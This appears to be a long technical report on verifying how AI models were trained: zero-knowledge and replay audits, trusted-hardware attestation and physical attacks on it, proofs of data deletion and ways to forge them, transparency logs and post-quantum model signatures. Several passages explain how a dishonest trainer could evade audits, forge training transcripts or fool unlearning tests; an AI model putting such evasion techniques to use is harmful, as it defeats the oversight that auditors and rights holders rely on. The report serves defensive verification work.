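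The plan is therefore closer to a zero-knowledge replay check than to a proof of the whole run, and like a replay check, it can miss tampering in steps it doesn't sample. The $326,000 pays for 10,610 challenges, only ten of which cover a complete step. Even if every challenge fell on a different step, the auditor would check at least part of only about 11% of the steps, so poison concentrated in one step would probably go undetected. The plan is better at detecting whether a developer used more computing power than it declared, which is the purpose its designers stress most. Extra steps would show up in the network traffic, and a check of seven random inputs would catch secretly doubled data 99% of the time.

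Much of the technology doesn't exist yet. Peigné and colleagues list 13 open problems. The one they call the riskiest is proving a backward pass in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic for a language model, which nobody has done even for a model with one million parameters. If this proves impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The taps also can't capture traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. The plan doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, although both are common in frontier AI training. In November, Xia and colleagues cited the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

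Other researchers would use the taps without the proofs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data center. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and the trainer would send it to a secure verification facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also favors checking the evidence on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature. A secure facility seems the more realistic way to keep the data secret in the next few years, because the verifier can re-run the training there on ordinary GPUs.

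### What trusted hardware signs

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program when it loads, and signs a report with a key built into the chip. The program can add a short value of its own. For a training run, the report might contain:

```
program hash      training code and system software
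firmware          version numbers
program's value   H(R1 || starting weights || final weights || challenge)
signature         key inside this processor
certificate       the manufacturer confirms that the key is genuine
```

The verifier sends a random number as the challenge, so the trainer cannot present an old report. The verifier checks the signature and certificate and compares the program hash with the hash of code it has reviewed.

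The processor's report confirms only which program ran. To tie the run to the corpus, that program must check every document against R1 before training on it. If the approved program accepts documents from a second folder without hashing them, the report will still be genuine, but the claim about the corpus will be false. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* suggests combining the two methods, using trusted hardware to confirm which code and settings the trainer used and zero-knowledge proofs to confirm the calculations.

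Trusted hardware runs the same arithmetic as ordinary hardware, so it avoids the mismatch between proofs and GPUs. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting data that leaves the protected area. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so this overhead is large. Peigné and colleagues add that NVIDIA's secure mode can't yet hash traffic between GPUs inside a machine at the speed they would need.

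Training on ordinary GPUs and using trusted hardware only for spot checks involves less overhead. Xia and colleagues describe a system by Jin and colleagues (2026) that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning, then recomputes randomly chosen parts of the run in a trusted environment. The system added 11% to 36% to the training time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples. At that rate, 1,048,576 documents would need 92 to 156 TB.

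### Attacks on trusted hardware

Namazi and colleagues give side-channel attacks as one reason to avoid trusted execution environments. A side-channel attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing or memory access patterns. Manufacturers can fix some of these weaknesses with updates, so a verifier should reject reports from old firmware.

Physical attacks are a bigger problem here, because the trainer is the party under suspicion and usually owns the machines. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail by placing a device, built from parts that cost less than $1,000, between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypted its memory, but the same value at the same address always produced the same encrypted bytes. By watching for repeats, the researchers recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including some that sign attestation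 reports. A trainer with such a key could sign a report for a training run that never happened. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against attackers with physical access.

Tamper-evident seals, cameras and surprise inspections would make such an attack harder to hide. The trainer could also rent machines from a cloud company that has no stake in the result, much as the AIBoMGen platform trains models on a developer's behalf. The verifier then has to trust that company not to help the trainer cheat.

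Every report also depends on the manufacturer, which certifies the keys. A manufacturer could certify a false key, or a government could force it to. Peigné and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to international agreements, because only a few companies make the chips and rival states may not trust them. They expect that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach data centers.

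### When each route is worth its cost

If the trainer is willing to show its data to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, a replay is usually the better choice because it takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and doesn't require trusting a chip manufacturer.

Proving every step makes sense for small models and short fine-tuning runs on very sensitive data. At VeriLoRA's reported speed, a hospital that fine-tunes a 13-billion-parameter model on 1,000 patient records could prove the run in about nine days on one GPU, or in a few hours on 50 GPUs. This could be worthwhile if the hospital has to convince a regulator who isn't allowed to see the records. The hospital would still need a way to tie the training batches to a signed dataset, which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* provides in principle.

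Trusted hardware is the practical choice for larger models when both sides trust the manufacturer and someone other than the trainer controls the machines. A company that already rents its GPUs may need few changes. Trusted hardware is much less convincing when the trainer has its own data center and a strong reason to cheat, as a government might.

Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor trusted hardware can currently give strong evidence about a 70-billion-parameter training run on the trainer's own cluster. The trainer can still prepare for better methods by hashing its intermediate values during training and keeping the checkpoints, data order and seeds. Xia and colleagues recommend research on this approach, in which trainers commit first and prove only sampled steps later. The trainer has to publish the commitments during the run to rule out backdating.

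## Proving that removed data has left the weights

The 300 withdrawn documents are gone from version 2 of the corpus, but the trainer made the 140 GB checkpoint from version 1, so the model may still repeat passages from them. A rights holder who asks for proof of deletion could mean any of three claims:

- The document is no longer in the corpus.
- The trainer computed the current weights without it.
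- The weights behave as if it had never been there.

The trainer can prove the first claim with hashes alone, using a redactable signature or a sorted tree. The second claim is about a computation, so proving it takes a replay or a proof of training. The third compares the model with one retrained without the data, which usually doesn't exist. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) defines success as making predictions close to those of the retrained model, but anyone who had that model could release it instead.

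If the second claim is true, so is the third. The reverse doesn't hold, because a trainer can train a model not to output information that is still in its weights.

### Retraining without the documents

Exact unlearning means training again on version 2, which would take the hypothetical trainer another 7.4 days. The SISA method tries to reduce this time. The trainer splits the corpus into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a document, the trainer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

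Sharding works well for removing a single document, but not for 300 scattered ones. With 32 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of the 300 is (31/32)^300, or about 0.007%, so the trainer would almost certainly have to retrain all 32 models. Sharding does reduce retraining if the withdrawn documents all come from one supplier and the trainer has kept that supplier's data in one shard.

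Restarting from an intermediate checkpoint also saves little when many documents are withdrawn. The trainer could go back to the last checkpoint before the first withdrawn document, which saves half the run on average for one random document. With 300, the first usually appears within the first few steps.

A verifier can check the retraining in the same ways as any other training run. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that when each shard of the data has its own model, the trainer needs new proofs only for the models it retrained.

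### Editing the weights instead

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights in far less time. One method, amnesiac unlearning, records how much each document changed the weights during training and later subtracts that change. Take a model with one weight, where each training step moves the weight halfway towards the document's value. The documents are 4 and 8, in that order:

```
trained on both documents           0 -> 2 -> 5
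first document's change subtracted  5 - 2 = 3
retrained without the first         0 -> 4
```

Subtraction gives 3 instead of 4 because the first document also affected the size of the second step. Amnesiac unlearning is also poorly suited to large training runs. The 300 documents fall into about 260 of the 1,024 steps, and each step's update mixes 1,024 documents. Subtracting those updates whole would undo about a quarter of the training, while storing a separate change for every document would take about 147 petabytes.

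A more practical method trains the model further on the withdrawn documents with the sign of the training update reversed, so that it gets worse at predicting them. It is hard to know when to stop. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compared eleven approximate methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. It tested whether each model forgot the chosen facts, kept the others, avoided revealing what it had unlearned, and gave the provider a measurable indication of the deletion. No method passed all four tests. Four methods failed only one, and three of those four damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

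Tiwary and colleagues treat text as deleted when the model assigns it a clearly lower probability than the original model did. Where an unlearning method produces no clear drop, they train the model to produce one. This may help a provider track its own deletions, but it is weak evidence for anyone else, since a dishonest provider could lower the probability of the exact wording without removing the underlying knowledge. Their final system also drafts answers with the original model and rejects drafts that contain removed content. It may behave as if it had never been trained on the documents, but it still uses the original weights.

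Tests of a model's answers are generally easy to fool. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built an attack that changes a model's answers but preserves its internal representations, and it fooled such tests about 97% of the time. They propose comparing the internal values of the original and edited models instead. This is harder to fake, though a trainer who knows the test could presumably train against it too.

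A trainer can prove which edit it made. In Maheri and colleagues' system, a provider tells a phone which weights to set to zero in its personalized copy of a model. The phone adjusts other weights to limit the damage, then proves in zero knowledge that it followed the instructions. For an image classifier, the proof took about two hours and was about 400 MB. The proof shows that the phone made the edit, but whether the edit removes the data's influence depends on how well the provider chose the weights.

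### A protocol for proving deletion

Eisenhofer and colleagues gave the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning, along with a protocol that meets it. The trainer publishes a commitment made of four hashes, covering the training state, the model, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. After each deletion it publishes a new commitment and proves that:

1. the new model results from applying the agreed unlearning method to the old one
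2. no record is on both lists
3. every record that was on the deleted list is still there

A person who asks for a deletion receives a proof that their record is on the deleted list. Because that list doesn't overlap with the training list, the record can't be in the training data. This proof takes less computation than a search of the much longer training list.

The list of deleted records is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the previous hash and one more record. To check a record, its owner starts from the hash just before it, adds the record and all later ones, and compares the result with the published hash. For the first of 300 deleted records, that takes 300 hashes, or 9,600 bytes, while a Merkle tree would need at most nine hashes.

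Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a trainer can't show that it deleted a record and later train on it again, unless it breaks the hash function or the proof system. They measured the cost on a linear regression model with 100 training examples of 10 numbers each:

| Step | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 100 examples | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Removing 10 by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
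| Removing 10 by subtracting their updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Removing 10 by reversed training | 53 s | 20 s |
| Showing an owner that a record is on the deleted list | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |

Subtracting stored updates is the simplest calculation, but it takes longer to prove than reversed training because the proof must also confirm that the updates are genuine. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, proving the training alone took 24 minutes, so such a proof is far from practical for a 70-billion-parameter model.

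The guarantee also has gaps that faster proofs wouldn't close. The trainer could put a removed record back in a later update, so owners must check every update or trust an auditor to do it. Each record includes its owner's identifier, so the same text submitted under another name counts as a new record. The protocol doesn't show which model the trainer serves to customers, either.

Wang and colleagues redesigned the protocol to leave the training list unchanged. The trainer commits to a mask with one bit per document, and the proof multiplies each document's contribution to the training by its bit. For the hypothetical corpus, the mask takes up 131 kB. The trainer combines each new mask with the old one so that a zero stays zero:

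```
old mask       1 1 0 1
new request    1 0 1 1
combined       1 0 0 1
```

The mask increased the size of the proof's equations by only 0.17% for a tiny neural network. It hides how many documents the trainer removed and where they were, so an auditor would need another proof to verify how many were removed.

### Why the weights alone prove nothing

The protocol proves a computation because an inspection of the weights can't settle the matter. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training with and without a given document can lead to the same weights. A training step uses only the average gradient of its batch, and different batches can have the same average:

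```
batch with the withdrawn document     gradients 1 and 5    average 3
batch without it                      gradients 2 and 4    average 3
```

A dishonest trainer can edit its transcript to replace every batch that contains a withdrawn document with a substitute of this kind, while keeping all the original checkpoints. Each step then passes a replay within the tolerance, and the transcript contains no record of the document. This is easier than forging a Proof-of-Learning log for a stolen model, because the trainer starts with a complete and genuine transcript.

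Thudi and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to define unlearning by how close the weights are to those of a retrained model, since a trainer could meet the definition by doing nothing. They argue that a trainer can support only the claim that it ran a particular algorithm, and that even this requires outside scrutiny. The argument seems right about what can be proved from weights, but it doesn't follow that forged transcripts are hard to detect.

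### How hard the forgeries are in practice

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in forged steps with the rounding differences between honest runs. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, these differences were at most about one millionth. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference. A verifier who sets the tolerance just above the honest differences would easily catch such forgeries.

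The results are less reassuring for the 300 documents, because most of the 260 affected steps contain only one withdrawn document among 1,024, and replacing a single example is the easiest case for a forger. With bfloat16, a less precise number format common in large training runs, some forgeries of one example in a batch of 100 had errors no larger than the honest differences. The largest model in these tests had under six million parameters, so they don't show how a 70-billion-parameter model would behave.

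Suliman and colleagues got exactly the same weights each time they replayed training on identical hardware and software, once they had turned off the automatic tuning that changes the order of additions. A verifier with the same equipment can therefore reject any difference. On a different type of GPU, even honest replays differed.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect forging to be difficult. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) show in *The Measure of Deception* that, under certain conditions, the share of possible data points that can imitate a given gradient to within a tolerance ε shrinks rapidly as ε decreases. Their bound is proportional to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance ten times tighter makes the bound 100,000 times smaller. They infer that forgers would need unusual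 data, which statistical tests could detect.

However, their result is about points drawn at random from a continuous space, whereas text is discrete and web corpora are full of near-copies. If version 2 still contains a reposted copy of a withdrawn article, that copy is an excellent substitute and looks normal. The copy is a problem even when the trainer is honest, because retraining on it teaches the model much the same thing. Wang and colleagues propose a proof that flags documents whose gradients are close to that of the withdrawn one, but removing those documents too could infringe their owners' rights.

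The best defense is to prevent the forger from choosing the batches. Choi and colleagues do this by deriving the order of the documents from the corpus, and Wang and colleagues do something similar by drawing the batches with a verifiable random function.

### Predicting the model that was never trained

If retraining is too expensive, a trainer could instead predict what the retrained model would do. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a way to make the prediction error as small as the trainer likes, though smaller errors require more resources. A trainer could use this method to settle whether a model produced a suspicious image because of a certain artist's work, by predicting how likely the same output would be if the model had been trained without that work.

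The method treats the trained model as a function of how much each document is ignored. In the one-weight example, let a and b be the shares of the two documents that training ignores, from 0 to 1. Working through the two steps gives

final weight = 5 − a − 3b − ab

With a = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives 4, which matches the retrained model. The last term matters when several documents are removed at once. Removing both documents gives 0, but adding up their separate effects would give 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. Gunn notes that earlier prediction methods generally assume that effects add up, so more computation can't remove their error.

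A real model has far too many of these terms to store. With a million documents, the pairs alone would give a trillion. Gunn's solution is to ignore all the documents slightly at once, in random proportions, and record how the result changes. Here are the first-order terms for two such mixtures:

```
proportions (a, b)    change in weight    estimated effect of removing document 1
(0.6,  0.8)           -3.0                2 x -3.0 x 0.6 = -3.6
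(0.8, -0.6)            1.0                2 x  1.0 x 0.8 =  1.6

average          = -1.0
```

The factor 2 is the number of documents. Each mixture alone gives a poor estimate, but the average is exact here because the two mixtures are at right angles. The real method uses random complex numbers and needs many mixtures. It records the higher-order terms at the same time, and the trainer doesn't need to know in advance which documents people will ask about.

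The proof assumes a property that Gunn calls stability, which requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. Gunn's only experimental support comes from small tests with microgpt, a minimal language model. The simplest version of the result covers only a fixed, small number of deletions. For 300 documents, Gunn's bound on the random error is useful only if each further order of terms is less than about 1/35 the size of the last.

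The required computation and storage rise with the square of the precision. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 requires storage for 100 models and about 100 times the original training computation. The hypothetical trainer would need two years on its cluster and 14 TB of disk space, but it could retrain without the 300 documents in a week. The method would be worthwhile only for a trainer that expects hundreds of separate questions about different documents.

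The probability that a model produces a particular long passage is close to zero whether or not the passage was in its training data, so an error of 0.1 would hide any difference. The model's loss on the passage would be a more informative measurement.

If stability holds for large models, Gunn's method would provide the missing reference for the third claim. An auditor could compare an edited model's loss on the 300 documents with the loss predicted for a retrained model, and reject an edit that removed too little or too much of their influence. But the trainer would do the precomputation, so the auditor would still need a replay or a proof to trust the prediction.

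### An edit log for weights

The trainer can record every change to the weights in a signed log, much like the chain of corpus versions. Model signatures can already name a parent model. The log adds the kind of edit and a commitment to the documents that the edit was meant to remove:

```
FIELD            ENTRY 1           ENTRY 2              ENTRY 3
parent           random, from R1   C1                   random, from R2
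kind of edit     training          reversed training    training
corpus           R1                R1                   R2
deletion set     none              D1                   D1
program          K1                U1                   K1
transcript       T1                T2                   T3
result           C1                C2                   C3
previous entry   none              hash of entry 1      hash of entry 2
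```

D1 is a Merkle root over the salted commitments to the 300 withdrawn documents. A verifier can check that these are the same 300 commitments that were removed between R1 and R2. Each rights holder can receive an inclusion proof of at most 288 bytes for their document.

A verifier can check entry 2 by re-running the entire edit instead of sampling it, because one pass over 300 documents takes about three minutes on the trainer's cluster. If the result matches C2, the trainer applied program U1 to C1 with those documents. The verifier cannot conclude from this that the edit removed the documents' influence from C2, and should still treat C2 as a model trained on version 1.

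Entry 3 takes much more work to check but supports a stronger conclusion. The parent field matters because a "retrained" model that starts from C1 inherits whatever C1 learned. If the starting weights and data order follow from R2 and the sampled segments pass a replay, the verifier has good evidence that the trainer didn't just relabel the old checkpoint. A trainer could still retrain in the new order and secretly add the 300 documents back, but would then have to do the retraining that cheats usually want to avoid.

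In Liu and Sharma's system, a verifier needs access to both the training data and the weights to confirm that a trainer left out a document. Ordinary buyers can't do this check, so an auditor will usually have to.

Every later entry has to be consistent with D1. If someone fine-tunes C3 on a new dataset, the log should include evidence that the dataset contains none of the 300 documents. The dataset should also exclude text generated by C1 or C2, since training on a model's output can transfer that model's traits, even when the output is just lists of numbers.

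The log can't show that anyone has stopped using C1. Buyers still have their copies, and the trainer could keep serving it to online customers who never see a hash. A signed withdrawal notice that names C1 would at least let model hubs and careful buyers refuse to load it.

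## Keeping the evidence valid for years

A signature made in 2025 may prove nothing in 2035, even if it is unaltered. By then, someone may have stolen the signing key, the certificate that names the key's owner will have expired, and mathematicians may have found a way to forge that kind of signature. The signature would still pass the mathematical check, but a verifier couldn't tell whether the trainer made it in 2025 or a forger made it recently. The trainer therefore needs independent evidence that the signature existed before the problem began.

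### What a stolen key permits

Suppose a thief copies the trainer's long-lived private key on 1 March and the trainer discovers the theft on 20 March. The thief can sign a poisoned checkpoint as the trainer and put any date in the signed statement, so a file made in April can appear to be a year old.

The trainer then revokes the key by announcing that buyers should no longer accept it. If buyers reject every signature made with the key, they also reject the genuine ones. If they reject only those dated after 1 March, the thief's backdated signatures pass. A trainer who regrets a signed statement can also falsely claim that a thief signed it.

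Trusted timestamps solve most of this:

1. The trainer hashes its signature and sends the hash to a timestamp authority, a service that never sees the checkpoint.
2. The authority adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together.
3. The trainer stores the reply with the signature.

Buyers can now accept signatures with a timestamp before 1 March and reject the rest. The trainer rarely knows exactly when its key was stolen, so it should choose an early cutoff and sign its recent releases again with a new key. If buyers also require a log entry for every signature, the trainer can search the log for signatures it didn't make.

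Buyers also need a safe way to learn the new key. The trainer can keep several root keys offline, use them only to sign the list of current release keys, and require, say, three of five to sign each list. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions that five keyholders signed Sigstore's root of trust in 2021.

Sigstore reduces the damage from theft by issuing certificates that expire within minutes. However, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access. The flaw involved malformed "small-order" public keys for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme. With such a key, one signature can be valid for many messages. An attacker could presumably obtain a properly dated signature once and attach it to other files later.

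### How a log shows that it has kept its history

A timestamp authority can lie about the time or lose its own key. A transparency log is easier to check, because its operator regularly signs a Merkle root over all the entries. Inclusion proofs work for a log as they do for a corpus, and consistency proofs show that a newer version of the log still contains every older entry, unchanged and in the same order.

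The tree of eight documents from the start of this report can serve as a small log. A buyer saved its root, 76e67dad, when it had six entries. It now has eight entries and the root 5dc9da79. The operator sends three hashes: d37ee418 for entries 0 to 3, 0ebc5d34 for entries 4 and 5, and ca854ea1 for entries 6 and 7. The buyer computes:

```
old root    H(01 || d37ee418 || 0ebc5d34) = 76e67dad

            H(01 || 0ebc5d34 || ca854ea1) = 6b47aaf2
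new root    H(01 || d37ee418 || 6b47aaf2) = 5dc9da79
```

The same two hashes, d37ee418 and 0ebc5d34, go into both roots, and they commit to the first six entries. If the operator had changed or deleted one of those entries, the buyer couldn't get both roots from the same hashes. For a log with a billion entries, the proof is about 1 kB.

Consistency proofs alone don't stop an operator from keeping two logs and showing one to buyers and the other to regulators, since each log is consistent with itself. Independent witnesses can prevent this. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if a valid consistency proof links the two. Buyers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

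The number of signatures buyers require determines how many witnesses must cheat for the operator to get two conflicting histories signed. If buyers require two signatures from five witnesses, none has to cheat, because the operator can show one history to two witnesses and the other to two different ones. If they require three, at least one witness must cheat by signing both histories, because any two groups of three overlap. If they require four, at least three must cheat, but the log becomes unusable whenever two witnesses are offline.

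A witness can add the time to its signature, which then also works as a timestamp, but it doesn't check whether an entry is true. The trainer should store the inclusion proof, the signed root and the witnesses' signatures with the checkpoint, because the log may have shut down by 2035.

### What the attacks of 2026 mean for signed models

Two engineers using AI coding agents broke the record for factoring RSA numbers, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. Their agents adapted existing software to run on GPUs.

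Anyone who factors an RSA key can sign as its owner, so buyers should reject model signatures made with 1024-bit keys. The usual estimate for the fastest known factoring method is that, compared with an 896-bit number, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work and a 2048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. The new factoring records therefore do not threaten signatures made with RSA-2048 or larger keys.

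HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard, was a new design that had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found in 60 hours by an AI model working with one researcher, that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Anyone can check the attack by running the code, which breaks a weaker version of the scheme within hours, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no signed model depended on it, but the case is a good reason not to rely on a single new scheme for evidence that must last ten years.

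A theoretical result about ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, came out on 30 November. ML-DSA relies on problems about module lattices, which are regular grids of points with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster as their degree, one measure of their size, grows. ML-DSA keeps the degree fixed at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, says the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-DSA. Attacks already known need far fewer operations.

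*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises ML-DSA users to change nothing for now. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards. Still, CIRG expects others to improve the attack, and nobody knows whether the improvements will matter in practice.

### The weakness that nobody has named

The news of 5 December may be more serious for existing signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had found in deployed cryptography lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. A day later, neither the companies nor the US government had named the algorithms or disclosed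 whether an attacker could break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

Outside experts have tried to infer the target from the official advice. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) notes that the list includes P-256 and Ed25519, the most common 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures, but not RSA, and concludes that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curve P-384 and RSA with at least 3072 bits.

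Google's behavior supports Valsorda. Its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, though Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that Google gave no reason. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that Chrome will keep trusting RSA-2048 for the same purpose, although experts used to consider P-256 stronger. Chrome will also keep accepting P-256 for individual websites, which suggests that an attack would take substantial resources. RSA may not be safe either, since Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, whose company received a briefing, telling people to assume the warning covers RSA as well as elliptic curves.

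Many signed models depend on P-256. Sigstore's tools normally create a P-256 key for each signature, and the earlier demonstration with two tiny files also used one. Given the announcement, a P-256 signature that first appears in 2030 with no independent date would be weak evidence. A forger who could compute private keys from public ones could also attack a certificate authority and issue certificates in any trainer's name. The announcement is no reason to think that anyone has forged a model signature.

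The weakness also seems unlikely to affect SHA-256. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of those standards, SLH-DSA, can be built on SHA-256. This isn't quite proof, because finding two inputs with the same hash might break a signed manifest but wouldn't break SLH-DSA.

### Choosing signatures that last

To forge an SLH-DSA signature, an attacker would have to defeat the hash function, H. The scheme grew out of a simple way to sign one bit. The signer picks two secret random values, a and b, and publishes H(a) and H(b). The signer later reveals a to sign 0 or b to sign 1, and anyone can check the revealed value by hashing it. Each pair is safe to use only once, so SLH-DSA arranges a very large number of similar keys under Merkle trees and includes the top root in the public key.

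The price is size, in bytes:

| Signature type | Public key | Signature | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | 64 | 64 | Elliptic curves |
| RSA-3072 | 384 | 384 | Factoring |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | Module lattices |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Module lattices |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Module lattices |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | Hash functions |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | Hash functions |

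Ivezic (2026), in *Cloudflare Adds Post-Quantum DNSSEC to 1.1.1.1 Resolver*, reports that even ML-DSA-44's 2,420-byte signatures are awkward for the Domain Name System. For a 140 GB checkpoint, however, 30 kB is negligible. Signature size matters here only if a supplier signs every document separately, since SLH-DSA-128s would then need 8.2 GB for the 1,048,276 remaining documents.

The trainer can also sign twice with different algorithms, so that a forger has to break both. A new internet standard, RFC 10073, combines ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic-curve signature in one composite signature (Ishikiriyama, 2026, *Two Signatures, One Certificate*). This protects against a flaw in ML-DSA as long as the older algorithm remains secure, but over ten years that one may be broken too. CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support and encourages combinations based on different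 mathematics. Signing a checkpoint with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-256s fits that advice, and the two signatures together take up 34 kB.

Two separate signatures help only if buyers require both, because otherwise an attacker can delete the one that is hard to forge. Hurst warns that certificates have the same problem, since software that trusts a new root is still exposed while it also trusts the old one. A buyer should therefore accept a P-256 signature alone only for releases timestamped before a fixed date.

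Neither Sigstore's public service nor the released model-signing tool appears to offer ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that the research organization MITRE found this problem to be common, with signatures lagging behind key exchange in post-quantum products. The model-signing tool accepts P-384 keys, which Valsorda considers a possible stopgap. Using them in the earlier demonstration requires changing `P-256` to `P-384` in one command.

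Until the tools catch up, the trainer can add a second signature over the finished signature file with OpenSSL 3.5 or later:

```
openssl genpkey -algorithm ML-DSA-87 -out pq.priv
openssl pkey -in pq.priv -pubout -out pq.pub
openssl pkeyutl -sign -rawin -inkey pq.priv -in demo.sig -out demo.sig.pq
openssl pkeyutl -verify -rawin -pubin -inkey pq.pub -in demo.sig -sigfile demo.sig.pq
```

The last command reports success, and demo.sig.pq is 4,627 bytes long. Replacing `ML-DSA-87` with `SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s` gives the hash-based version. Buyers have to run this check themselves, because the model-signing tool doesn't check the extra file.

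Hardware is another obstacle, because most older security chips for storing keys support only RSA-2048 and P-256, as Garrett notes. He estimates that extracting a key from the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in hardware may be safer than a strong one on disk. Because attacks get cheaper over time, that reasoning works for a login but not for evidence that has to last ten years.

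### Renewing evidence before it fails

The trainer can keep an old signature useful by getting a new timestamp on it while the signature is still infeasible to forge. The IETF's 2007 Evidence Record Syntax standard describes two kinds of renewal. If the algorithm behind a timestamp is weakening or its certificate is about to expire, the trainer has the old timestamp timestamped with a stronger algorithm. If the hash function is weakening, the trainer must hash the original files again with a new one and timestamp those hashes together with all the old evidence. This second kind is possible only if someone has kept the files. For the checkpoint, it means reading all 140 GB again, which takes minutes.

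Renewal is also why redaction built on hashes lasts longer than redaction built on RSA or pairings. In the hash-tree scheme, every reduced corpus comes with the same signed root, so a fresh timestamp on the supplier's signature also covers reduced versions that the trainer makes years later.

In the compact RSA schemes, each removal produces a new number. Suppose the trainer timestamps the supplier's signatures in 2027, someone breaks RSA in 2032, and the trainer removes 20 documents in 2033. The timestamp doesn't cover the new number, and a forger could compute an equally valid one for a corpus full of false documents. To link the new number to the old signatures, the buyer would need extra hashes or signatures, which the scheme was designed to avoid. Pairing-based accumulators have the same problem, and pairings are also on the NSA's list.

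Renewal can't restore secrecy. If the trainer gave an auditor an encrypted copy of the 300 withdrawn documents and protected the key with elliptic-curve cryptography, anyone who copied the file could read it once someone broke that cryptography. Such copies need post-quantum encryption from the start.

### A checkpoint signed in 2025 and checked in 2035

Suppose the hypothetical trainer released an earlier checkpoint in June 2025. It signed the manifest with a P-256 key, obtained a timestamp and registered the signature in a log. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), the final version of NIST's plan, came out in October. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030. It disallows them after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography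 After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). Johnson reported on 4 December that NIST is already planning a faster schedule, so the trainer shouldn't wait for those dates.

| When | What the trainer does | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Signs with P-256, gets timestamp A and a log entry | Later theft of the key |
| January 2027 | Packs up the evidence, signs the package with ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-256s, gets timestamp B | Later forgery of P-256 signatures |
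| 2030 | Gets timestamp C on the package and timestamp B | Expiry of the certificate behind timestamp B |
| If SHA-256 weakens | Hashes the 30 files again with a newer function and gets another timestamp | Two files with the same old hash |

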